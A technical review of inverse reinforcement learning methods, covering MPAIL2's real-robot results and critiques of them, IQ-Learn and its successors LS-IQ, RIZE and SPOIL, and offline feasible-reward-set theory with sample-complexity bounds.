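Each attempt on a physical robot takes real time, and someone has to put the objects back afterwards. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold et al., 2026) presents MPAIL2, a system that learns under these conditions. A person first steers a robot arm through a task 10 or 15 times, and MPAIL2 receives the recorded observations without the actions. The robot then practises while the system trains a reward, a model of the world, a Q-function and a policy together.

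Its predecessor, MPAIL, also chose actions by planning with a learned reward. Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) used it to drive a real vehicle from a single demonstration in *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*. But they trained it in simulation, and it needed fresh samples for every reward update.

Han and colleagues call MPAIL2 the first IRL method to learn visual manipulation on a real robot from scratch, but whether it is depends on what counts as IRL. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) had already trained a robot arm on a reward learned from images during practice, using a classifier adapted from AIRL. The classifier took its negative examples directly from the replay buffer, without importance weights. The arm learned to push a mug onto a coaster, drape a cloth over a box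 and shelve a book, and succeeded in all ten trials of each task. However, it needed 80 images of successful outcomes per task, and a person had to judge another 25 to 75 images during training. Without those judgements, its success rates were 0%, 100% and 60% respectively. MPAIL2's more defensible claim to novelty is that it uses no success labels during training.

### From camera images to an action

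MPAIL2 has five learned parts. An encoder turns each observation, usually two small camera images plus joint and gripper readings, into a list z of 512 numbers. A dynamics model predicts the next z from the current z and an action. These two learn only from their prediction error up to seven steps ahead, so neither depends on the task. The other three are a Q-function, a reward r(z,z') that scores a transition from one encoded observation to the next, and a policy that proposes seven actions at a time.

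To choose an action, MPAIL2 uses a version of MPPI, the planner in RDIRL, which goes through these steps:

1. It draws 512 candidate plans, 25 from the policy and the rest at random around the previous plan.
2. It uses the dynamics model to predict where each plan leads, and adds up the predicted rewards and the Q-value at the end.
3. It keeps the 64 best plans, weights them by the exponential of their scores and averages them.
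4. It draws new plans around that average, repeats the process for five rounds in total, and sends the first action to the robot.

The robot acts about ten times a second, so each plan covers 0.7 seconds, and the Q-function has to account for everything after that. The planner always uses the latest reward, so a reward update can change the robot's next action. A policy network would need many gradient steps to adjust to the new reward.

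### A reward trained against the robot's whole history

MPAIL2 adjusts the reward to minimise

loss = (average r over the buffer) − (average r over the demonstrations) + 0.1 × (gradient penalty)

The penalty here pushes the slope of r towards 1. The buffer has no size limit, so the robot's first clumsy episode still counts as much as its latest.

*Planning from Observation and Interaction*, an earlier version of the paper by Han, Shen and colleagues, gives two reasons for using all past data. The first is that the planner tries out random actions, so it needs a reward that is accurate well beyond the robot's current behaviour. The second, they argue, is that a reward trained only on current behaviour converges to a meaningless constant.

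The second reason isn't quite right for this loss. Han and colleagues cite the AIRL paper for it, but Fu and colleagues make the point there about GAIL's classifier. If the robot's recent behaviour matched the demonstrations exactly, the two averages in the loss would be equal for every reward, leaving only the penalty. Any reward with a slope of 1 would minimise the penalty, whichever direction it rose in, but a constant reward wouldn't, because its slope is 0. The robot would therefore learn an arbitrary reward, which is no more useful to it than a constant one.

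Using the whole buffer avoids this problem. Suppose a share m of the buffer matches the demonstrations. That share cancels out when the buffer average is subtracted from the demonstration average, leaving 1 − m times the difference between the demonstrations and the rest of the buffer. When half the buffer looks like the expert, the signal for learning the reward is still half its original size, and all of it comes from the contrast with the robot's other behaviour.

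The drawback, as with the other replay-buffer methods, is that the reward depends on the learner's past behaviour. The demonstrations don't fix its scale either. Suppose the reward is linear in one dimension and the demonstrations lie a distance d from the buffer data. The loss is then lowest at a slope of 1 + 5d, so the reward is steep while the robot behaves very differently from the expert and flattens as the robot improves, regardless of how much the expert cares about the task.

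### Results on two robots

Han and colleagues report more than 96 training runs on real robots across all methods. Each method had three random seeds and 50 evaluation trials per task, or about 17 trials per seed. A Franka arm did the pushing and mug tasks, and a Kinova Gen3 arm did the pick-and-place task. Behaviour cloning, here a diffusion policy, learns to copy the demonstrator's actions without practising. The table gives success rates in percent. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest success rate and "last" is the final one.

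| Task | MPAIL2, best | MPAIL2, last | No planner, best | No planner, last | Behaviour cloning, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block past a line | 100 | 62 | 64 | 34 | 94 |
| Pick up a block and place it | 82 | 68 | 16 | 16 | 12 |
| Put a mug on a plate | 55 | 35 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Push a block, video-only demonstrations | 63 | 59 | 29 | 25 | 25 |

The pick-and-place result is the most convincing. When the cloned policy missed the block, it often continued the motion without it. After about ten minutes of practice, MPAIL2 learned to go back and retry the grasp, although nobody had demonstrated this or designed a reward for it.

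According to the abstract, the 82% result took under 40 minutes of training, which is hard to reconcile with other figures in the paper. The best checkpoint came after 140 episodes. In a later test on the same robot, Han and colleagues equate 50 fewer episodes with a saving of about 20 minutes. At that rate, 140 episodes would take about 56 minutes.

In the first three rows, "without actions" is also a weak restriction. The recordings include the position of the robot's hand, and the actions are commands to move that hand, so the difference between two successive observations reveals most of the action. Han and colleagues infer actions this way in one of their own simulations. The video-only test is stricter, because the reward depends only on images from a fixed camera. MPAIL2 still did more than twice as well there as behaviour cloning, which was given the actions. However, the video showed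 the same robot, so the test doesn't show that MPAIL2 can learn from a person's movements.

Reinforcement learning with prior data (RLPD), an off-policy method that fills half of each training batch with demonstrations, scored 0% on every real task. It received the actions as well as a reward. For pushing, the reward came from tracking the block, and for the other main tasks an operator labelled progress by hand. Han and colleagues suggest that a learned reward can be more informative than a hand-designed one.

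The 0% result is weak evidence for that claim. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) reached 100% on three real tasks using RLPD, with under an hour of training per policy. They used 20 demonstrations per task and an image encoder pre-trained on a large photo collection, whereas Han and colleagues withheld pre-training from every method. Luo and colleagues also list many gradient updates per robot step as one of the three changes that define RLPD, but the settings for MPAIL2's baseline specify only one update per step. Doubling the practice on the pushing task didn't help. Elsewhere, Han and colleagues describe the comparison more fairly, as one of efficiency under small, equal budgets.

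### Removing one part at a time

The next table shows percentage success rates in simulation for the best checkpoint, over five seeds. The version without a planner or world model is close to discriminator-actor-critic. The version in the fourth row keeps both but trains the reward, Q-function and policy only on recent behaviour.

| Version | Push, exact state | Push, images | Pick-and-place, images |
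|---|---|---|---|
| MPAIL2 | 88 | 82 | 58 |
| No planner | 32 | 49 | 41 |
| No planner or world model | 43 | 59 | 33 |
| On-policy reward, Q-function and policy | 36 | 4 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning | 60 | 32 | 47 |

Removing the planner hurts performance in every simulated and real test, but the world model's contribution is less consistent. On the real robots, the version without a planner or a world model never succeeded, while the version that lacked only the planner reached 64% on pushing. In simulation, removing the world model as well as the planner sometimes raised the best score. The difference may arise because a world model seems to bring success sooner, which matters most when practice is short. After 100 episodes of simulated pushing from images, the version with a world model but no planner succeeded 40% of the time, while the version with neither was still at 0%.

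Off-policy training makes the largest difference on the image tasks, but this test doesn't isolate the reward. It restricts three components to recent data at once, so the failure could come from a Q-function or a policy that had too little data. A cleaner test would restrict only the reward to recent episodes.

The on-policy version also rarely succeeded at the image tasks. Han and colleagues suggest that its reward failed because recent episodes cover few situations and the reward quickly fits whatever the robot happens to be doing. This is a better explanation here than the robot matching the expert too well, which can't have been the cause because the robot rarely succeeded.

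### Why success peaks and then falls

On the real robot, the success rate of MPAIL2's pushing policy fell from 100% at its best checkpoint to 62% at its last. When final checkpoints are compared, behaviour cloning scores 32 points higher on that task, and the two methods nearly tie on the mug task. MPAIL2 trains without success labels, but choosing when to stop still required them, because finding the best checkpoint meant testing many saved versions and counting successes.

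Picking the maximum also inflates the score if the same trials are used to choose the checkpoint and to report its success rate. If ten checkpoints all truly succeeded 75% of the time and each were tested on 50 trials, the best score would average about 84%. That effect is too small to explain the 38-point drop in pushing.

The encoder is one source of instability, because it can make the next z trivial to predict by giving every observation the same z. MPAIL2 avoids this in part by training the encoder slowly and not training it on the reward and Q-function losses. In simulated pushing, Han and colleagues also trained the encoder on those losses, as a well-known planning method with a fixed reward does. In four of five seeds, the encoded demonstrations shrank almost to a single point for part of training. The reward could then no longer distinguish them from the robot's own data, and the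 average number of successes per run fell from 244 to 100.

The experiment adds both losses at once, so it doesn't show which one causes the collapse. Either could, because the reward loss improves if every demonstration frame moves to the highest-scoring point, and the Q-function is easier to fit if all frames look alike.

Another source is the changing reward. Han and colleagues took saved checkpoints from simulated pushing and ran each one twice, once with the planner and once with the policy alone. The table gives the success rates in percent.

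| Training iteration | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 48 | 70 | 41 | 36 | 34 |
| Policy alone | 22 | 36 | 34 | 58 | 63 |

Early on, the reward changes quickly and the policy lags behind it, so planning adds about 30 points. Once the reward settles, the policy catches up and outperforms the planner. These figures don't match the main simulation results, where MPAIL2 with its planner still succeeded 73% of the time at iteration 500 of the same task. The runs or the evaluations must differ, so the order of the two rows is more informative than the exact numbers.

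In simulation, the learned reward agreed with the true one about as well late in training as before. Han and colleagues therefore attribute the decline to the planner's search, because the average of its best plans had drifted away from the single best plan. This may not explain the decline on the real robot. In a separate real pushing run, one plan received almost all the weight at each step, so the planner did hardly any averaging. The planner weights plans using a fixed temperature, but the scale of the learned reward can change during training, so the amount of averaging may differ between tasks and over time.

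They also suggest that the reward itself may be a cause. The demonstrator never lost control of the block and so never had to recover it, whereas the robot constantly has to. As the reward becomes more precise, it may penalise recovery for looking unlike the demonstrations. If so, the reward no longer matches what the demonstrator wanted, since a person who loses the block presumably still wants it past the line.

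### Does the reward track the task?

Success rates can't settle this, because a robot can keep succeeding with a reward that has stopped ranking its episodes correctly. In another simulation, Han and colleagues compared MPAIL2's usual reward, which scores the observed change from z to z', with one that scores z and the action. Both led to the same success rate. Late in training, the usual reward had a rank correlation of 0.27 with the true return of newly collected episodes, while the action-based reward had 0.00. Once the robot moves like the demonstrator, its actions no longer distinguish good episodes from bad ones, but the outcomes still do.

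On the real robot, Han and colleagues found that episodes with a higher average reward tended to leave the block closer to the goal, and the correlation was strong. But reward networks with random, untrained weights produced correlations of similar size, because almost any function of the table image changes with the block's position. Half of these untrained networks should get the direction of the correlation right by chance. The trained reward had the correct direction at every checkpoint they tested, which is modest evidence that it tracks the task.

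### What transfers to a new task

For the transfer tests, the robot first learned to push or place a block in one direction. Han and colleagues then supplied demonstrations of the task in the opposite direction and continued training from the first task's final weights. The table compares this with training from scratch.

| New task | Starting point | Best success | Episodes to best | Last success |
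|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the other way | First task's weights | 90% | 60 | 64% |
| Push the other way | Scratch | 88% | 140 | 80% |
| Place the other way | First task's weights | 94% | 93 | 47% |
| Place the other way | Scratch | 53% | 143 | 43% |

Transfer clearly speeds up learning, but its advantage mostly disappears by the last checkpoint. In the pushing task, the robot that started from scratch ended 16 points ahead. The early gain seems to require planning. Without it, transferred weights reduced the best pushing score from 53% to 14%, perhaps because the old policy kept pushing the wrong way. A planner can reject the policy's proposals when they score badly under the new reward.

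None of this shows that MPAIL2 recovered the demonstrator's reward. The old reward favoured the opposite direction and was retrained on the new demonstrations. When Han and colleagues transferred only the encoder and the dynamics model, and trained the reward, Q-function and policy from scratch, the robot learned about as well as it did with all the weights transferred. The benefit apparently came from what the encoder and dynamics model had learned about how the arm and block look and move, which a robot could learn without any demonstrations.

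Fu and colleagues' test with the altered ant bears more directly on reward recovery, because it kept the reward and changed the dynamics. Han and colleagues don't run an equivalent test on MPAIL2. It would involve freezing the reward after the pushing task, discarding the policy and the Q-function, and having the robot relearn the same task with a heavier block or a more slippery table. The encoder would also have to stay frozen, because the reward is computed from its output and would become meaningless if the encoding changed. MPAIL2's reward has one advantage here, because it scores the transition that occurs rather than the action. But no theorem guarantees that it matches the true reward up to potential shaping.

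## Reading the reward off a Q-function: IQ-Learn

MPAIL2 and the other replay-buffer methods train their rewards against a mixture of the learner's past policies, so the reward depends partly on what the learner used to do. Another group of methods learns a value function in place of the reward, which removes the average over the learner's current behaviour from the objective. One of them, IQ-Learn, recovers a reward from the value function by subtraction.

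### ValueDICE and its change of variables

Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, introduced ValueDICE, which has the same aim as the later OPIRL: to minimise the KL divergence from the learner's occupancy to the expert's. They write the divergence with an auxiliary function x:

−KL(ρπ‖ρE) = minₓ { log E_expert[exp x(s,a)] − E_π[x(s,a)] }

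The best x is log(ρπ/ρE), up to a constant. The second average is the awkward one, because it needs fresh samples from the current policy. ValueDICE replaces x with the difference between a new function ν at one step and its discounted expected value at the next:

x(s,a) = ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')], with a' drawn from π

As in OPIRL, every ν along the learner's trajectories then cancels except the one at the start:

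log E_expert[exp(ν(s,a) − γE[ν(s',a')])] − (1 − γ)E[ν(s₀,a₀)]

ValueDICE minimises this over ν and maximises it over the policy. It needs the expert's transitions, some starting states and actions sampled from the policy, so it can run without interacting with the environment.

The function ν is a kind of Q-function for log(ρπ/ρE), which the policy is trained to keep low. This works for imitation but is useless for recovering a reward, because once the learner matches the expert, the log-ratio is zero everywhere and as uninformative as GAIL's classifier.

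With one demonstration per task, ValueDICE did about as well as discriminator-actor-critic or better on every MuJoCo task except Walker. To add variety, it mixes in 10% replay-buffer data on both sides of the comparison. This changes the divergence, but matching the expert is still the best solution because the same buffer data appears on both sides. Sun, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SoftDICE for Imitation Learning*, object that the mixing changes the matching problem. Their stronger objection is that the logarithm is outside the average, which biases gradients from small batches, although Kostrikov and colleagues found that the bias did little harm on their benchmarks.

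*Deterministic and Discriminative Imitation (D2-Imitation)* (2021), however, reports that ValueDICE is sensitive to the choice of demonstrations and sometimes fails to learn the expert's policy. Kang cites later work that attributes ValueDICE's advantage over behaviour cloning entirely to differences in architecture and regularisation.

### The telescoping identity

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, apply the same cancellation to maximum-entropy IRL. Let V be any function of the state, and let ρ be a policy's occupancy measure, scaled to sum to one. Then

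E_ρ[V(s) − γV(s')] = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗE[V(sₜ)] − (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹E[V(sₜ₊₁)] = (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

The second sum is the first without its t = 0 term, so subtracting it leaves only the term for the starting state. This holds whichever policy produced the trajectories, provided they all start from the same distribution, so expert recordings or old transitions can replace samples from the current policy.

In the two-room world with V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 and γ = 0.9, the right-hand side is zero if every trajectory starts in A. V(s) and γV(s') both average 8.1 for the expert and 4.5 for a learner that moves at random. The difference between the two averages is therefore zero for both policies, although the expert spends much more time in B.

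The identity requires the discounted weights in ρ, but a replay buffer usually samples its transitions uniformly. Over long trajectories, the average is then (1 − γ) times the mean value of all visited states, which is 0.9 for the expert and 0.5 for the random learner. This treats every visited state as a starting state. ValueDICE is designed to do this, on the grounds that an expert policy should be right wherever it starts. For a method that recovers a reward, the discrepancy between 0.9 and 0.5 causes a problem described below.

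### One function instead of two

Maximum-entropy IRL looks for the reward under which the expert does best relative to the learner's best reply, where the learner also earns an entropy bonus. IQ-Learn replaces the reward in this problem with a Q-function, using the inverse soft Bellman formula:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')], where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Each Q gives exactly one reward, and Q is automatically the optimal soft Q-function for it. The learner's best reply is therefore exp(Q − V), with no reinforcement learning problem to solve. Its expected reward plus entropy equals E_π[V(s) − γV(s')], which telescopes. With a squared penalty on the reward, IQ-Learn maximises

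J(Q) = E_expert[r − r²/(4α)] − (1 − γ)E[V(s₀)]

where r is short for the formula above and a larger α means a weaker penalty. ValueDICE has to train ν and the policy against each other, whereas J has a single unknown. Garg and colleagues prove that J is concave in Q if the bracketed term rises with r, which holds for rewards below 2α. The guarantee covers the values of Q, not the weights of a neural network that represents it.

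Each training step draws a batch of expert transitions for the first term and estimates the second by averaging V(s) − γV(s') over another batch. This second batch comes half from the learner's replay buffer and half from the expert in the online form, and entirely from the expert in the offline form. Garg and colleagues found that estimating the second term from only the recorded starting states made the network overfit the values at those states. With continuous actions, the sum in V is intractable, so a soft actor-critic policy approximates exp(Q − V). After training, the reward for any transition is Q(s,a) − γV(s'). *Beyond Imitation* (2025) derives the same objective for deterministic environments without discounting.

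Trained to imitate a single demonstration of the simulated Humanoid, IQ-Learn nearly matched the expert's return, reaching 5,227 against 5,313. ValueDICE reached 645 and discriminator-actor-critic reached 381.

### What the data determine and what the penalty chooses

Kang's lecture note applies the telescoping identity to the expert's own occupancy. Leaving out the penalty, the objective becomes

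E_expert[Q(s,a) − γV(s')] − E_expert[V(s) − γV(s')] = E_expert[Q(s,a) − V(s)] = E_expert[log π(a|s)]

This is the log-likelihood of the expert's actions, the quantity that behaviour cloning maximises. So with exact averages, the dynamics affect the result only through the penalty. Adding any function c(s) to all the Q-values in a state adds the same amount to V(s) and leaves the likelihood unchanged.

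In the two rooms, log π is one Q-function that fits the expert, and the formula turns it into the first reward in the original two-room table. Adding 10 to both Q-values in B leaves the policy the same, but the formula then gives the second reward in that table. Each choice of c has one such Q-function.

The penalty selects one of the matching rewards. When the penalty is weak, this is the one with the smallest mean square over the expert's data. The table gives this reward for the same 90–10 expert, first with recordings that start in A and then with recordings that start in B.

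| Recordings start in | A, move | A, stay | B, stay | B, move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.49 | −1.98 | 0.30 | −1.19 |
| B | −0.93 | −2.09 | 0.22 | −0.94 |

The expert's preferences and policy are the same in both rows, but the reward for moving out of A nearly doubles in size. This is because the penalty weights each state by how often the expert visits it, which depends on where the recording started. Kang attributes the choice of reward to the penalty and says it does not statistically identify the true reward.

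In the online form, weighting buffer transitions equally also affects the recovered reward. If half the second batch comes from the random learner, adding 10 to the values in B raises the unpenalised objective by 0.2, although it doesn't change behaviour. Only the penalty stops this shift from growing, so a weaker penalty allows a larger shift. The recovered reward then depends on the learner's past again, which the change of variables was meant to avoid.

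A strong penalty also distorts the policy. For the 90–10 expert in a single-state world, a learner with α = 0.5 takes the preferred action only 78% of the time. The distortion matters little in most of Garg and colleagues' experiments, which scale the entropy bonus down to 0.01 or less. At 0.01, the learner takes the preferred action 89.8% of the time.

The penalty also has a sampling problem when outcomes are uncertain. Kang shows that squaring a residual computed from one observed next state adds γ² times the variance of V(s'), and more data doesn't remove this term. If a move from A to B succeeds half the time, with V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 10, the extra term is 20.25. The penalty therefore pushes the values of the possible outcomes closer together, even when the expert prefers one of them.

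### A correlation of 0.99

Garg and colleagues tested the recovered reward by comparing its total over each episode with the true return. On Hopper, with 10 demonstrations, the correlation was 0.99, against 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL, which assigns a reward of 1 to expert transitions and 0 to the learner's transitions. IQ-Learn's correlation was 0.99 on CartPole, 0.92 on LunarLander, 0.86 on HalfCheetah and 0.67 on the Atari game Pong.

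Episode length may account for part of the correlation. CartPole gives the same reward at every step, so any learned reward that is roughly constant and positive would correlate almost perfectly with the return. Hopper also gives a reward for every step the robot stays up. HalfCheetah episodes normally have a fixed length, and the correlation there is lower, though still high.

They also compared IQ-Learn with classical maximum-entropy IRL on a small grid, using a table of values instead of a network. The two methods recovered very similar rewards, and IQ-Learn was more than three times faster because it doesn't have to recompute the soft values for every candidate reward. This is good evidence that the algorithm solves the problem it was designed to solve. But both methods learned in a single environment, so neither result shows what happens in another.

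Correlating returns over episodes can't test it either. In a deterministic world, shaping changes the discounted return of a long episode only by an amount that depends on the starting state. The returns under the five rewards in the original two-room table therefore correlate perfectly over long episodes from A. Yet once the doors stick, the probability of the preferred action varies between 0.80 and 0.98 depending on which of the five rewards is used.

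The reward that IQ-Learn returns has a more specific weakness. Since Q(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s), it can be rewritten as

r(s,a,s') = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s')

The last two terms are potential shaping based on the state the agent actually reaches, so only log π(a|s), the myopic reward from earlier, affects behaviour. A maximum-entropy agent trained on it in a new environment will reproduce the old policy exactly. For example, if a wall now blocks the corridor that the expert always took, the agent will keep walking into the wall.

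Averaging the reward over the old environment's next states gives r(s,a), which lets the agent adapt, but how it adapts depends on the shaping that results from the penalty. Both rewards in the table above predict 0.89 when moves fail half the time. That is close to the 0.88 for an expert who cares only about being in B, but wrong for an expert whose true reward gives 0.80. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards depend on the dynamics, which rules out simple transfer. They also propose a variant with state-only rewards, and in a small maze the reward it learns is high on all sides of the goal. Their theorem for an idealised version guarantees steady progress on an entropy-regularised match to the expert's state distribution, but it doesn't guarantee that the method recovers the reward.

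### Rewards with no lower limit

At the optimum of J, the reward satisfies

r = 2α(1 − ρπ/ρE)

It can never exceed 2α, but it falls without limit where the learner goes and the expert doesn't. With continuous actions that is almost everywhere. Garg and colleagues therefore applied the penalty to the learner's samples as well in their continuous control experiments, although their theory covers only the expert's. Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out what this change does. With equal amounts of both kinds of data and a penalty weight c, the best reward is

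r = (1/c)(ρE − ρπ)/(ρE + ρπ)

which always lies between −1/c and 1/c. Completing the square in the objective shows that it pulls the reward towards 1/c on expert transitions and −1/c on the learner's. IQ-Learn with this penalty is thus close to SQIL, with fixed rewards of opposite sign.

This view exposes a mistake in how IQ-Learn handles the end of an episode. Like the adversarial methods before discriminator-actor-critic, it gives everything after the end a value of zero. With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, a learner that receives −1 at every step forever has a value of −100, while one that falls over immediately receives −1 and then nothing, so falling looks much better than carrying on. LS-IQ gives the absorbing state after a learner's episode a value of −1/(1 − γ) = −100. Falling then has a value of −1 + 0.99 × (−100) = −100, and the incentive to fall disappears. In a toy task where a point has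 to reach a goal without touching a region that ends the episode, the IQ-Learn agent couldn't reach the goal consistently, but the corrected agent could.

After an expert's episode, LS-IQ sets the same value to +100. If the expert and the learner finish in the same state, that state then has two opposite values, but the derivation assumes that its value doesn't depend on the policy.

LS-IQ also clips its Q-value targets to the range that these rewards allow, and it trains Q towards a fixed value of 100 on every expert transition instead of an estimate based on the next state. The fixed target improved performance significantly in the ablations. An extra critic that corrects the policy update for the new penalty, which depends on the policy, made little difference. On six simulated robots, LS-IQ matched or outperformed the competing methods, and it kept most of its performance when it had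 to infer the expert's actions from the states. *RAPID* (2025) uses LS-IQ to train drones that navigate by camera.

The fixed target makes the method worse at recovering the reward. If Q and V are both 100 everywhere the expert goes, the inverse formula gives 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1 at every step of every demonstration. The reward then marks which transitions are the expert's but doesn't show which of them the expert valued.

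Karimi and Ebadzadeh (2025), in *RIZE*, replace the fixed reward targets with two adaptive ones, which follow the average recovered reward on the expert's data and on the learner's. They also train the critic to predict the whole distribution of returns. With three demonstrations, RIZE was the only method in their comparison to reach expert level on Humanoid. Karimi and Ebadzadeh prove that the rewards stay between the two targets, but the bound is weak because the targets follow the rewards. Where the expert's and learner's data don't overlap, the objective pushes each reward 1/(2c) beyond its target, the target then moves toward the reward, and the gap between the two targets can keep growing. In practice, the rewards stabilised on HalfCheetah and Ant with ten demonstrations, presumably because the learner had learned to behave like the expert.

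Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, trace the instability to IQ-Learn's main simplification, jumping straight to the best policy for each Q. This can leave a very uneven function to optimise, which then needs heavy regularisation. Their method, SPOIL, drops the penalty and the entropy bonus and changes the policy gradually, multiplying its action probabilities by exp(ηQ) in each round, where η is a small step size. If a linear function of known features can represent the Q-function of every policy, SPOIL comes within ε of the expert's return using a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², even when the expert's own policy is too complicated for the learner to represent. The guarantee covers only the return. In each round, SPOIL uses the Q-function that best separates the expert's actions from the current policy's, so applying the inverse Bellman formula to it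 would give a reward that reflects the learner's remaining mistakes more than the expert's goals.

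## Recovering a reward from a fixed dataset

IQ-Learn's offline form trains only on recordings of the expert, which are all that some applications have. A hospital can't try out treatments to test a candidate reward, and the doctors who made the records may not be available to answer questions. Even with unlimited data, shaping leaves part of the reward undetermined. A fixed dataset adds to this ambiguity because it may not show what would have happened if the expert had acted differently.

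### Which rewards the data allow

Since 2021, much of the theory has focused on recovering the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the expert's behaviour optimal, and has left the choice of a single reward for later. *Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) adapts this idea to fixed datasets.

Suppose an expert starts in a hall with two doors, spends one step choosing a door and one step in the room behind it. The expert always takes the left door, which leads to a library. The building also has a garden, which the expert never visits. The dataset contains nobody opening the right door, so it could lead to the garden or to the library. For an expert who strictly maximises total reward, a reward is feasible if

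r(left) + r(library) ≥ r(right) + r(whatever is behind the right door)

The table checks five candidate rewards against both possibilities.

| Left door | Right door | Library | Garden | Feasible if right leads to garden | Feasible if right leads to library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | yes | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | no | yes |
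| 0 | 5 | 3 | 0 | no | no |

In the fourth row, the garden has the highest reward in the building, which is consistent with the data. If the right door leads to the library, the expert would go left even if the garden's reward were a million.

Lazzati and colleagues define two sets of rewards. The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that are feasible under every transition model consistent with the data, and the super-feasible set contains those feasible under at least one such model. The first two rewards in the table belong to both sets, the next two only to the super-feasible set, and the last to neither. The true feasible set lies between the two, and they prove that no tighter pair of bounds can be learned from the data. Their definition of feasibility is also less strict than the older one, which required the expert's policy to be optimal in every state. Whether a reward meets the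 older requirement depends on what the expert would do in the garden, which no amount of this data can show.

The third reward describes an expert who finds the right door more pleasant but gives that up for the library. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the only data are a deterministic expert's recordings, every reward in the sub-feasible set is at least as high for the expert's action as for any alternative in the same state. The set therefore excludes the third reward and any other under which the expert gives up immediate reward for more later. Explaining such behaviour is a large part of the reason to infer a reward instead of copying actions.

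A second dataset, from a policy that sometimes opens the right door, removes this limit by showing that the door leads to the garden. The third reward is then certainly feasible and the fourth certainly isn't.

### IRLO and PIRLO

IRLO, the simpler of the two algorithms that Lazzati and colleagues propose, uses episodes from both the expert and the behaviour policy. It records which states the expert visits and which actions the expert takes there. One visit per state and time step is enough, because the expert is deterministic. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting transitions in the behaviour policy's episodes. The behaviour policy must have a nonzero probability of taking the expert's action in every state the expert visits.

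The output is a test that accepts or rejects any candidate reward, because the set of rewards is infinite and can't be listed. For each action the expert didn't take, the test computes the highest and lowest value that action could have, letting the transitions vary freely wherever the dataset has no samples. A reward is in the estimated sub-feasible set if the expert's action is at least as good as the best case of every alternative, and in the super-feasible set if it is at least as good as the worst case of every alternative.

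Let H be the number of steps in an episode, Z the number of combinations of step, state and action that the behaviour policy can reach, and S_max the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. To get both sets right to within ε with probability 1 − δ, IRLO needs on the order of

H³ Z log(1/δ) (log(1/δ) + S_max) / ε²

behaviour episodes, plus enough to see every reachable combination once. The error ε is the largest distance from a reward in one set to the nearest reward in the other, relative to the size of the rewards. It counts differences more heavily where the behaviour policy goes more often. The number of expert episodes doesn't depend on ε, but rare states still make it large. A state that comes up in 1% of episodes takes 299 episodes to see with 95% confidence.

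With finite data, IRLO may accept a reward that is not feasible. PIRLO guards against this by putting a margin of error around every estimated transition probability. It includes a reward in the sub-feasible set only if the reward is feasible under all models within the margin, and excludes one from the super-feasible set only if it is infeasible under all of them. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimates. This sorts rewards into feasible, infeasible and undecided, and Lazzati and colleagues suggest using the result to sanity-check rewards from other IRL algorithms.

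This adds a term of order H⁶/(ρ_min ε²) to the bound, where ρ_min is the lowest probability with which the behaviour policy reaches any step, state and action on the expert's path. With H = 10, Z = 100 and ρ_min = 0.01, this term is 1,000 times as large as IRLO's. This is only an upper bound, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the extra term.

Training a policy still requires choosing one reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, average the feasible set over a bounded region that gives every policy equal weight. For a deterministic expert, the average, after rescaling, is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action in the states the expert visits. For a maximum-entropy expert who visits every state, it is log π(a|s), the V = 0 reward from the original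 two-room table. The learner can estimate both averages from expert data alone. However, they are little more than a record of the expert's choices, and in the paper's grid-world simulations, agents following the resulting policies mostly try to replay the expert's actions.

### How many episodes, and the role of coverage

Zhao and colleagues start from the formula of Ng and Russell, which turns any value function V and any set of penalties for avoided actions into a feasible reward. The formula contains the transition probabilities and the expert's choices, so a learner that estimates these badly gets the wrong reward for a given V. Their offline algorithm, reward learning with pessimism (RLP), estimates the whole formula at once. The number of episodes it needs is of order

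H⁴ S C* log N / ε² + H² S C* η / ε

For their online algorithm, the number is

H⁴ S A log N / ε² + H² S A η / ε

Both ignore logarithmic factors. The symbols are:

- H, S and A are the numbers of steps per episode, states and actions.
- ε is the allowed error. For a given V and set of penalties, the error is the average difference between an evaluation policy's value under the estimated reward and under the true formula's reward, at the worst time step. The guarantee covers the worst choice of V and penalties.
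- N counts how many value functions it takes to approximate all those of interest. Its logarithm is at most about S.
- η is 0 if the expert only answers whether an action is one it would take. If the expert supplies sampled actions, η is 1 divided by the lowest probability it gives to any action it uses.
- C* is the coverage coefficient, an upper limit on

(1/HS) Σ d_eval(h,s,a) / d_b(h,s,a)

Here d_eval(h,s,a) is the probability that the evaluation policy is in state s and takes action a at step h, and d_b is the same probability for the behaviour policy that collected the data. The sum runs over all steps, states and actions. If the evaluation policy can reach any state-action pair at a step where the behaviour policy never reaches it, C* is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

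C* can be very large even when the behaviour policy can reach every state. An example is a corridor with as many cells as steps, where the evaluation policy always walks forward and the behaviour policy walks forward or turns back with equal probability. The behaviour policy walks forward at every step through step h with probability 1/2ʰ, so the ratio at that step is 2ʰ. C* is about 20 with 10 cells and about 5,200 with 20 cells. The online bound replaces C* with the number of actions, which is 2 here. The online guarantee is also stronger, since it holds for every evaluation policy at once.

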